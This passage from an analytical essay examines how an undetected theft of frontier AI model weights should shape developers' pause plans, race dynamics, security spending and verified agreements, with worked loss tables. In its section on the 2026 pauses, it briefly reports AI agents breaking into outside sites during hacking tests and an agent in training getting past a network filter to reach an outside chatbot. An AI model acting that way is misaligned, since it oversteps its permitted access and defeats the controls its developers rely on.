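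The gap can still change through chip sales, smuggling, rentals or a government pooling its chips. Most of these changes involve physical goods or contracts, which are harder to hide than a copied file. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and analysts could see the drop in trade figures.

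An advantage in compute limits how quickly the thief can make progress after a theft, though it does not restore the lead the developer lost. In the six-month example, a rival working at a quarter of the developer's pace would end the pause one month ahead instead of four.

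## How should a plan weigh a theft it cannot observe?

A developer can estimate how much a secret theft would harm it, but it can't observe whether one has happened. Let *p* be the probability that a rival secretly has the developer's best model. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that *p* is low. The developer can still work out how large *p* would have to be for another plan to be better. It then only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below that value, which is easier than estimating *p* exactly.

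### A worked example

Suppose a developer can pause alone and rely on its lead, continue at full speed, or follow a hedged plan. The hedged plan is designed to give acceptable results whether or not the lead is real, and might combine a shorter pause with urgent software repairs. The table gives each plan an invented loss, where higher is worse. The losses stand for everything the developer wants to avoid, from its own accidents to a hostile state gaining power.

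| Plan | Loss if the weights are secure | Loss if a rival has them | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone | 10 | 40 | 10 + 30*p* |
| Continue | 25 | 30 | 25 + 5*p* |
| Hedged plan | 14 | 27 | 14 + 13*p* |

Pausing alone is the best plan if the weights are secure and the worst if a rival has them, because the rival pulls ahead during the pause, as in the six-month example. Continuing is risky in both cases.

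A plan's expected loss is the average of its two losses, weighted by how likely each case is. At *p* = 0.2, pausing alone has an expected loss of 16 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40), compared with 16.6 for the hedged plan and 26 for continuing.

If the only options were pausing alone and continuing, the developer should pause as long as *p* is below 0.6. With these numbers, the possibility of theft doesn't justify continuing at full speed unless theft is more likely than not. The hedged plan beats pausing alone once *p* is above about 0.24, and it beats continuing at any *p* because its loss is smaller whether or not a theft has happened.

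The threshold of 0.24 depends on only two numbers. Hedging leaves the developer 4 points worse off if the weights are secure (14 − 10) and 13 points better off if a rival has them (40 − 27), so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than 4/(4 + 13), or 4/17.

Now suppose the hedged plan has a loss of 20 if the weights are secure. The extra loss from hedging rises to 10 and the threshold to 10/23, or about 0.43. The plan protects against theft as well as before, but the developer needs a much stronger suspicion of theft to justify it. Agreement also becomes harder, because two directors who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.7 would both choose the earlier version of the hedge but would disagree about this one. A developer that can't measure *p* may therefore gain more by reducing the extra loss from its hedge than by arguing about *p*.

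The losses are as uncertain as *p*. If the thief has so little compute that it gains little ground during a pause, the loss from pausing alone after a theft might be 30 instead of 40. Hedging at the original cost of 4 would then reduce that loss by only 3 points, and its threshold would rise to 4/7, or about 0.57. The developer should vary the losses as well as *p* and check whether its choice stays the same.

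### Choosing without a probability

Another way to choose, called minimax regret, does not use *p*. A plan's regret in each case is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for that case. If the weights are secure, pausing alone has no regret, the hedged plan has a regret of 4 and continuing has 15. If a rival has the weights, the hedged plan has no regret, continuing has 3 and pausing alone has 13. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the plan whose worst regret is smallest, which is the hedged plan at 4, compared with 13 for pausing alone and 15 for continuing.

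Expected loss and minimax regret lead to different choices when *p* is low. At *p* = 0.1, pausing alone has an expected loss of 13 and the hedged plan 15.3, so a developer going by expected loss would pause alone. The choices differ over a wider range of *p* if hedging causes a larger loss in the secure case. If that loss is 20, the hedged plan's worst regret is 10, still the smallest of the three plans, but its expected loss is higher than that of pausing alone until *p* reaches 0.43.

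Minimax regret still relies on an implicit assumption about probability. When a developer compares two plans, one better if a theft has occurred and the other better if it has not, the rule picks the plan that would have the lower expected loss if both cases were equally likely. A developer with good reason to think theft is unlikely would be ignoring that evidence by using the rule.

Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change the rule's result. Suppose the example with the expensive hedge also includes a very long pause, with a loss of 5 if the weights are secure and 60 if a rival has them. The lowest possible loss in the secure case is now 5, which raises the hedged plan's worst regret to 15. The worst regret is still 13 for pausing alone, and it is 33 for the very long pause. The developer would now switch from the hedge to pausing alone, although the new plan has the highest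 worst regret of the four.

Minimax regret is most useful when the developer has almost no idea what *p* is and has already settled on a sensible list of options. Otherwise, the threshold from the expected-loss calculation is a better guide, because it shows how much the choice depends on *p*.

### What race models find about knowing a rival's capability

The worked example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In a real race, each side decides how careful to be partly based on what it believes about the other. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of technology races.

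*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

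The paper compares three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For each, it finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The table below applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
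|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both races are safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to compensate, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Whether it is safer for teams to know about their rivals or only about themselves depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

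*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves a state's chances. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety. Sharing information about both states' capabilities makes the race safer, except when decisiveness is high. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, but two states that learn they are close will both cut safety.

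The paper's historical cases illustrate both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and did not set off a race, partly because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model because the authors selected them to illustrate it.

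Neither paper models a theft that only the thief knows about. In both models, each side's capability is random and independent of the other's, whereas a theft makes the rival's capability depend on the leader's. In these models, either both sides know their rival's capability or neither does. Emery-Xu and colleagues name espionage as a subject for future research.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can be extended to the missing case. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and suppose that the leader believes it is 0.6 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, the highest at which the other team would gain nothing by cutting safety to overtake it. The outcome then depends on what the rival has stolen and who knows about it:

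- If the rival has stolen nothing, the leader wins and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.
- If the rival has secretly matched the leader's capability, it only needs to be slightly less careful than the leader. It wins, and the chance of disaster is still about 40 percent.
- If the rival has secretly closed half the gap, it has to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to win. The chance of disaster rises to about 70 percent.
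- If the rival has matched the leader and both teams know it, each cuts its safety to zero to get ahead of the other, and disaster is certain.

In this model, a complete secret theft changes who wins but hardly changes the risk of disaster, and the theft would be more dangerous if the leader found out. The last result depends on the teams being unable to make agreements, but real developers that learned they were evenly matched could propose a joint pause. The model also assumes that the thief fears disaster as much as the leader does and that the race has only one round.

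A theft that closes the gap may also change whether the weaker side uses a dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Theft would let it catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of that work, report that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. In that case, closing the gap could reduce the risk.

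### Hidden progress and pausing

More recent models include time, so each side can slow down and watch what the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each stop permanently, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm also has little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium has this outcome.

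In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the best model is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, after a fixed delay. Suppose that safety improves half as fast as a firm can develop models at full speed, and that the delay is six months. A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps pace with safety will gain a lead of three months of full-speed work before the rival notices.

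Fudenberg and Koh find that the effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain mutual restraint however short the delay is.
- If the risk is moderate, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.
- If the risk is high, they can sustain it whatever the delay, because racing ahead would not pay even if nobody noticed.

Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every delay, so a high risk makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

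Fudenberg and Koh don't model theft. Their firms start level, and both know it. A thief can gain a hidden advantage much faster than a firm that has to do the research, and if it never releases the stolen model, the delay never ends. In the moderate range, this would probably make mutual restraint fail. The high range is more encouraging, because a developer there has a reason to hold back even if it can't observe its rival. But mutual restraint still requires the rival to see the danger in the same way.

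One proposal is that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. This would help between companies that agree to it, but it would not reveal a stolen copy on servers the evaluators can't visit.

### Does the risk of theft weaken the case for racing?

Winning a race to AGI is worth less if a rival can steal the winner's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give this as one reason states should not race. People who favour racing often expect the first state with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this may require a large lead, which is unlikely while AI companies can't stop capable states from stealing their models' weights.

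One model of the choice between racing and holding back gives each outcome a score. In the version that supports racing, two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing scores higher whatever the other state does. A revised version lowers the score for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. It also lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because theft, sabotage and other obstacles make a decisive advantage less likely. A state that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing. Only the order of the scores matters, not their exact values.

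But a state that expects its rival to race still gets 1 point for racing and 0 for holding back, so racing is never the worse choice in the revised version. The argument therefore depends on whether the rival can be persuaded to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no state is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They also argue that deterrence and agreements can change the rival's choice.

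The possibility of theft should also change the score for holding back while a rival races. A state that holds back could steal from one that races, so falling behind would be less disastrous than a score of 0 implies. If that score rose above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival. This only helps a state that is able and willing to steal, and a private company that stole would be breaking the law.

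Theft can also be a reason to go faster, since a stolen copy falls behind only if the leader keeps improving its own model. The risk of theft is a stronger argument against racing for a state that hopes to win once and then dominate, because a thief could take that advantage away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument isn't conclusive. The thief also needs the skill to use and improve the model, and AI might help developers prevent theft.

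If theft makes racing less attractive, better security could make it more attractive. A state that could keep its model to itself would gain more by winning, and its rival would lose more by coming second. In the scores above, good security could restore the 4 points for racing alone.

This is a drawback of security, but probably not a good reason to leave weights exposed. A lead that rivals can't steal also makes it safer to pause, and in the worked example a lower *p* favours pausing alone. Poor security would let in more thieves than the rival government, including criminals who might sell the model to anyone. A developer can protect its weights while being open about what its models can do, which could reduce the fear that a rival is secretly far ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that kind of openness makes a race safer unless the race is highly decisive.

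### Preventing theft or planning for it

A developer could spend its money on preventing theft instead of on plans for coping with it. Good security protects every measure that depends on a lead, whereas a hedge against theft has to be built into each plan separately.

In the worked example, suppose that better security lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.1. The best plan changes from the hedged plan, with an expected loss of 19.2, to pausing alone, with an expected loss of 13. The developer's expected loss falls by 6.2 points, and it can go back to the simpler plan. If the same effort lowers *p* only to 0.3, the hedged plan remains best and the expected loss falls by just 1.3 points.

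Hedging also makes security somewhat less valuable. With the hedged plan available, lowering *p* from 0.4 to 0.1 saves the developer 6.2 points. Without it, the developer would pause alone at either probability, and the same reduction would save 9 points. A developer with a good hedge should therefore be less willing to accept very expensive security, but 6.2 points is still a large gain.

Security strong enough to stop a capable state would slow research. Staff would have to wait for approval to run experiments, fewer of them could use the newest models, and teams would share fewer results. Safety research could slow more than most work, because much of it involves testing the strongest model in many ways. Researchers who study a model's inner workings also produce large amounts of data, which might contain information about the weights. If these delays added 3 points to the loss in every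 case, the gain from lowering *p* to 0.1 would fall from 6.2 to 3.2. If they added 7, the delays would outweigh the gain.

The benefit of better security is uncertain too. Experts consulted for the RAND report that defined the security levels disagreed about what the highest ones require. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable agencies. Better security still helps a developer that can't reach SL5, because fewer groups could then steal its model.

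Attackers will also respond to the developer's choices. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker sees this before deciding how hard to look for weaknesses. An attack may not be worth the effort if the defender is likely to find the weakness first or repair it soon after a break-in. By contrast, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes how a defender's investment in AI for its defences can increase what an attacker gains from using AI to wear them down. How much spending lowers *p* therefore depends partly on how the thief responds.

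*Defensive Sufficiency* also distinguishes between preventing a break-in and limiting how long it lasts. Quick repairs can protect models a developer trains later, but they can't take back weights a thief has already copied.

The worked example gives a rough value for finding out about a theft. A developer that knew whether its weights were secure would pause alone if they were and use the hedged plan if they weren't. This knowledge is worth most when *p* is close to the threshold of 0.24, where it saves about 3 points. It is worth little when *p* is near 0 or 1, because the developer would probably choose correctly anyway. Without the hedged plan, knowing could save as much as 6 points, at *p* = 0.6, so a developer with a good hedge loses less by not knowing.

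Better security also cannot undo a theft that has already happened. If there is a 25 percent chance that a rival already has the current model, perfect security from today onward would leave *p* at 0.25, still just above the threshold for hedging. For a model the developer hasn't trained yet, the same security would bring *p* down to zero. Hedging is therefore most useful for the models a developer already has, and security spending is most useful before it trains the next one.

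## Can a pause rule work without assuming a lead?

A developer that promises to pause has to set the conditions before it can know whether a rival has stolen its model. Anthropic makes such a promise in Appendix A of its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. One part of the promise explicitly depends on the company's lead.

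### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A mostly concerns "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research. If developers usually raise their effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) ninefold a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in one year, equal to two years of ninefold growth.

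The appendix has three scenarios. The last column of the table is an inference about what each promise would do after a theft that Anthropic had not noticed.

| Scenario | Anthropic's promise | If a rival secretly has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads: it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic delays alone while the thief carries on |
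| Competitors are careful: strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does | Anthropic delays to match the rivals it knows about while an unknown one holds the same model |
| A competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Little changes, because the better safeguard still helps |

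Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and that it will then use its best judgement. It also keeps the right to pause in other situations. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in an April note on its policy page because readers had found the earlier wording unclear. In version 3.4, the company goes a little further, stating that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic is therefore free to pause after a theft, but not obliged to.

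The scenario in which Anthropic leads may already be half fulfilled. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

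The promise to delay also depends on clear evidence about competitors, which looks harder to find. Amodei wrote at the end of November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that is right, another American company could probably build such a model soon, so the promise to delay would not apply, even without a theft.

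### Two opposite errors

If a theft went undetected, Anthropic would wrongly believe it still had a lead, so it would keep delaying while the thief worked with the same model.

The delay could last a long time. To end it by making its models safe, Anthropic would need a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe much more likely. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security. Until Anthropic reached that level, a capable state would have a better chance of stealing the model, so the delay would cover the period when the lead is easiest to lose. A rival that stole the model at the start of the delay and improved it at a quarter of Anthropic's normal pace would be three months ahead after a year.

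It is also hard for a company to have clear evidence of a lead if its security standard leaves out some of the most likely thieves. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers its standard had to stop. It reasoned that the dangers it was guarding against were more likely to come from users who tricked the model past its safeguards than from the few employees able to steal it. That may be sound for preventing misuse, but a claim to a lead depends on stopping those employees. Under this standard, Anthropic could hardly ever claim a lead if it read "clear evidence" strictly, and a looser reading would count only the rivals it knew about.

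The opposite error is that mere suspicion can end the promised delay. Anthropic needs clear evidence to start the delay, but the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An odd entry in a security log or a rival's sudden improvement might be enough to change that belief. A rival could even end the delay by bluffing, as Khrushchev did about missiles, although a rival that hoped to overtake the leader would prefer it to stay paused.

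Once the delay ends this way, Appendix A has no intermediate step, such as a shorter pause or a slower pace, so the company could go straight back to full speed. With the invented losses from the earlier worked example, returning to full speed is better than pausing alone only if the probability of theft is above 0.6, and the hedged plan is better than either.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to conclude that it has lost its lead. As a check, the policy requires both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs regularly on its risk decisions, to approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with other developers plays a major role. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models, subject to redaction. The board and the Trust can question a claim that a known competitor has caught up, but they would find it much harder to judge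 a suspected theft, because Anthropic might have little more than a log entry to show them.

### The pledge that ignored rivals

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. When it replaced that promise, Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models came out before the results were ready.

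Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The old pledge avoided both errors because Anthropic did not have to believe it had a lead to start a pause, and could not end a pause by doubting that lead. But after a hidden theft, Anthropic might have stopped for years, trying to meet a standard it couldn't reach alone, while the thief continued. Like any pause by one developer, this would have guarded against that developer's accidents but not against a hostile state getting ahead.

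A trigger tied to the developer's own risk is still a good starting point because a developer can test its own models, but testing takes time, so the trigger may come late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the research threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

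If the July models crossed the threshold, Anthropic's November announcement came almost four months late, about as long as the whole pause in the six-month example. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that it might notice a big acceleration only afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic can act before test results arrive. But outsiders then have to judge a forecast, and Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. If a rival has already stolen the company's research documents, the redactions hide that roadmap from everyone else but not from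 the rival.

### Pauses with a time limit

A time limit on the pause caps how far a developer can fall behind if its lead is false. In the six-month example, a six-week pause would put the developer at most six weeks behind a thief working at the developer's full pace, and about a week and a half behind one working at a quarter of that pace. If the lead is real, even a rival working at the developer's full pace would be about four and a half months behind when the pause ends.

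The cap has no effect if the developer keeps renewing the pause out of habit. Four six-week terms add up to 24 weeks, nearly the whole six-month lead. Each renewal should therefore depend on something the developer can check, such as a safety test that a few more weeks would complete.

The review is also a good time to search for signs of theft. Suppose each search has a one in five chance of finding a past theft. After four reviews, there would still be a 41 percent chance (0.8^4) that the theft was undetected, so the searches help but don't justify an open-ended series of renewals.

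Amodei has proposed a different kind of time limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

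Gould and Bostock intend this as a criticism, since Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain a year or two. For a developer unsure of its lead, however, a shorter delay also limits how far it could fall behind. A delay of 126 days would fit inside a real six-month lead. If a rival secretly had the same model and worked just as fast without waiting, the developer would end up about four months behind with the 60-day wait and just over one month behind with the 14-day wait. These figures come from a single forecasting model and may not apply to a thief with much less compute.

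Theft weakens the waiting period, because a thief that copies the new model on the day training finishes can use it for research at once, while the company that made it is still waiting.

### Stopping only some of the work

A developer can stop training more capable models while continuing its safety and defensive work. If its lead is real, the pause gives it the time it wanted. If a rival has the model, the rival still gains ground in capability, but the safety findings and software repairs remain useful.

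A partial pause can also use the leader's advantage in compute, the one advantage that theft doesn't reduce. Earlier figures put American compute at roughly 16 times China's. If a leader with that advantage gave its idle training chips to defenders, it could run about 16 copies of the model to look for weaknesses for every copy the thief could run. It would lose that benefit if it left the chips idle during the pause.

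Safety work is hard to separate from capability work because better training data and better ways of finding a model's mistakes can make it both safer and more capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts alignment (making models behave as people intend), security and other safety research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company decides for itself which projects are exempt. An outside reviewer could help draw the line, but a company would still have an incentive to label its most promising research as safety work.

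### Pausing only when others do

In another design, the developer pauses only once its rivals have verifiably paused too. That way, it doesn't stop alone and fall behind a rival that has secretly stolen its models. If every relevant rival really stops, any thief among them stops too, but inspectors would need some way to check that the thief wasn't still using a hidden copy.

If the lead is real, this rule wastes it, because the developer keeps building riskier models until everyone else agrees to pause, even though it could safely have stopped for a few months. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this type, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to act on it.

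One compromise is a short pause that continues only if others join. Lifland (2026) suggests a sequence of this kind in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks the leader should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead.

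A government that had secretly stolen the leader's model would learn less from the signal. It would know that the leader was pausing in the belief that its lead made this safe, so the pause would be weak evidence of what the leader would do in an equal race. But the offer to negotiate doesn't depend on a lead, and a government that feared losing control of the stolen model would have its own reason to accept.

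### Matching a rival's pace

If talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have the leader resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

A leader with a real lead can judge its rivals' speed from the models they release. If one of them secretly has the leader's own model, this evidence is misleading, because that rival may release nothing or something weaker. The leader would then match a pace that doesn't account for the competitor it most needs to worry about.

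The leader could instead assume that the rival already has the leader's best model and ask how fast the rival, with its current compute, could improve that model. The rival's pace is *r*, as before, and the leader's chosen pace is *s*, both as fractions of the leader's full speed. If they start level, the leader is (*s* − *r*) × *t* months ahead after *t* months. The table shows the result after six months.

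| Leader's pace | Thief at 1/16 of the leader's full pace | Thief at 1/4 | Thief at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.4 months behind | 1.5 months behind | 3 months behind |
| Quarter speed | 1.1 months ahead | Level | 1.5 months behind |
| Half speed | 2.6 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead | Level |
| Full speed | 5.6 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

A leader at half speed stays level with, or ahead of, any thief in the table. If it chooses quarter speed and has underestimated the thief, it falls behind half as far as it would have by stopping. The leader needs only an upper estimate of *r*, which it can base partly on the rival's chips, and doesn't need to know whether a theft has happened. If there was no theft, the rival starts several months further back, and the leader has been more cautious about its lead than it needed to be.

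The pace of public models is a poor guide to *r* because it partly reflects distillation. A rival that reached the frontier would have no stronger model to distill, so its progress would probably slow.

Matching works only while the rival can't steal again, since each new theft would let the rival catch up. Slowing down also protects less against accidents than pausing does, since a developer at half speed is still training models that it may not be able to control. If its tests show a serious danger, it may have to stop even if the rival gains on it.

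### Presuming theft below a security level

A developer can also decide in advance, based on its own security, which models to treat as stolen. It would act as if a rival already had any highly capable model trained or stored below SL4, and would count on a lead only for models kept at SL4 or above from the start.

Presuming theft would remove both errors in Anthropic's clause. A hidden theft couldn't leave the developer pausing on a false premise, because its plan would already account for the theft. For the same reason, a suspicious log entry couldn't end the pause. The developer would know from its own security audits whether the presumption applied.

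The protection leaves the developer worse off if its lead is real. In the worked example, the hedged plan had a loss of 14 when the weights were secure, compared with 10 for pausing alone. A developer that presumed theft would accept those 4 extra points of loss however likely it thought theft was, which would be a poor choice if theft was in fact very unlikely.

The rule could also reward bad security. A company that wanted to keep racing might leave its weights at SL3 and argue that it had no lead to use for a pause. To prevent this, the presumption should come with duties. For example, the company could be required to pause for a fixed period, continue afterwards at no more than half speed, and delay training its next model until it could store that model more securely. Better security would then give the company more freedom.

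SL4 wouldn't rule out theft by a top-priority state operation, and algorithmic secrets could leak even if a developer's weights were safe. The presumption only replaces a question nobody can answer with one an auditor can mostly answer.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In July, agents being tested for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August.

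On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, within days, announced a second, wider pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the decision instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

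Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In August the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In all these cases the developer stopped because of something it had seen its models do, and it didn't need to know how far ahead it was to make that decision.

By contrast, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that no specific incident or security concern prompted the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve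 safety*, Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect its weights. It could keep working on models it had already trained.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, partly to better protect its weights from theft. Improving security before training is the right order, since it can still protect a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet. If a rival did have the current model and improved it at a quarter of Anthropic's pace, the rival would gain about a week and a half during a complete six-week stop.

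Judgements about the lead did influence the length of the delay, or at least how Amodei described it. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would pause for six months, or at all if it believed a rival was equally advanced. OpenAI's pauses don't show this either, since the ones with a known end lasted only weeks.

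Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). If a rival had copied Mythos in February, the rival would have had it for four months while most potential defenders did not.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how long the November delay was. As Tech Trenches notes, outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, although a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would have to rely on the company's own account.

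## Do verified agreements hold if one side secretly has the other's model?

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement instead of trusting its word. A verified agreement could let two rivals slow down together, but it will hold after a secret theft only if it limits things that inspectors can still see.

### What inspectors can see

Chips are the easiest part of AI to check because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and the largest data centres need as much electricity as a city. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, inspectors could now or soon verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training or to running finished models. They could also check where training data came from and whether a developer had complied with safety evaluations. Harack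 (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify international agreements. He is more doubtful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because those rules face severe political obstacles.

Inspectors might find a stolen copy of a model, but they could never show that there were none. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the whole file fits on a one-terabyte drive smaller than a pack of cards. The drive uses no power in storage, and its owner can encrypt it or make more copies. Even a government that admitted a theft and wanted to make amends couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy.

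An agreement that limits compute can therefore outlast a hidden theft better than one that limits who has which model.

| What the agreement limits | How inspectors check it | Effect of a secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Factory and customer records, site visits, power use | None: the thief has no more chips than before |
| Size of new training runs | Monitoring of chips in known data centres | The limit still holds, but the thief already has a model it would otherwise have had to train |
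| Which models run in known data centres | Re-running a sample of the work | The thief has to use hidden chips or pass the copy off as its own |
| Who holds which model | No reliable method | One side has already broken the limit and nobody else knows |

A thief that signs an agreement may have to give inspectors a list of its models. If it leaves the stolen model off the list, it can run the copy only on hidden chips. If it declares the copy as its own work, it can use it openly, but the other side learns how capable the thief is and can adjust its plans. Inspectors could also ask how the thief trained the model and check the answer against their records of chip use. They would have no records from before the agreement, so a thief could more easily pass off an older model as its own.

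### How a stolen model shortens breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a dangerous advantage. Nuclear negotiators use the term for the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. An agreement is safe only if breakout takes longer than the other parties need to notice the cheating and stop it.

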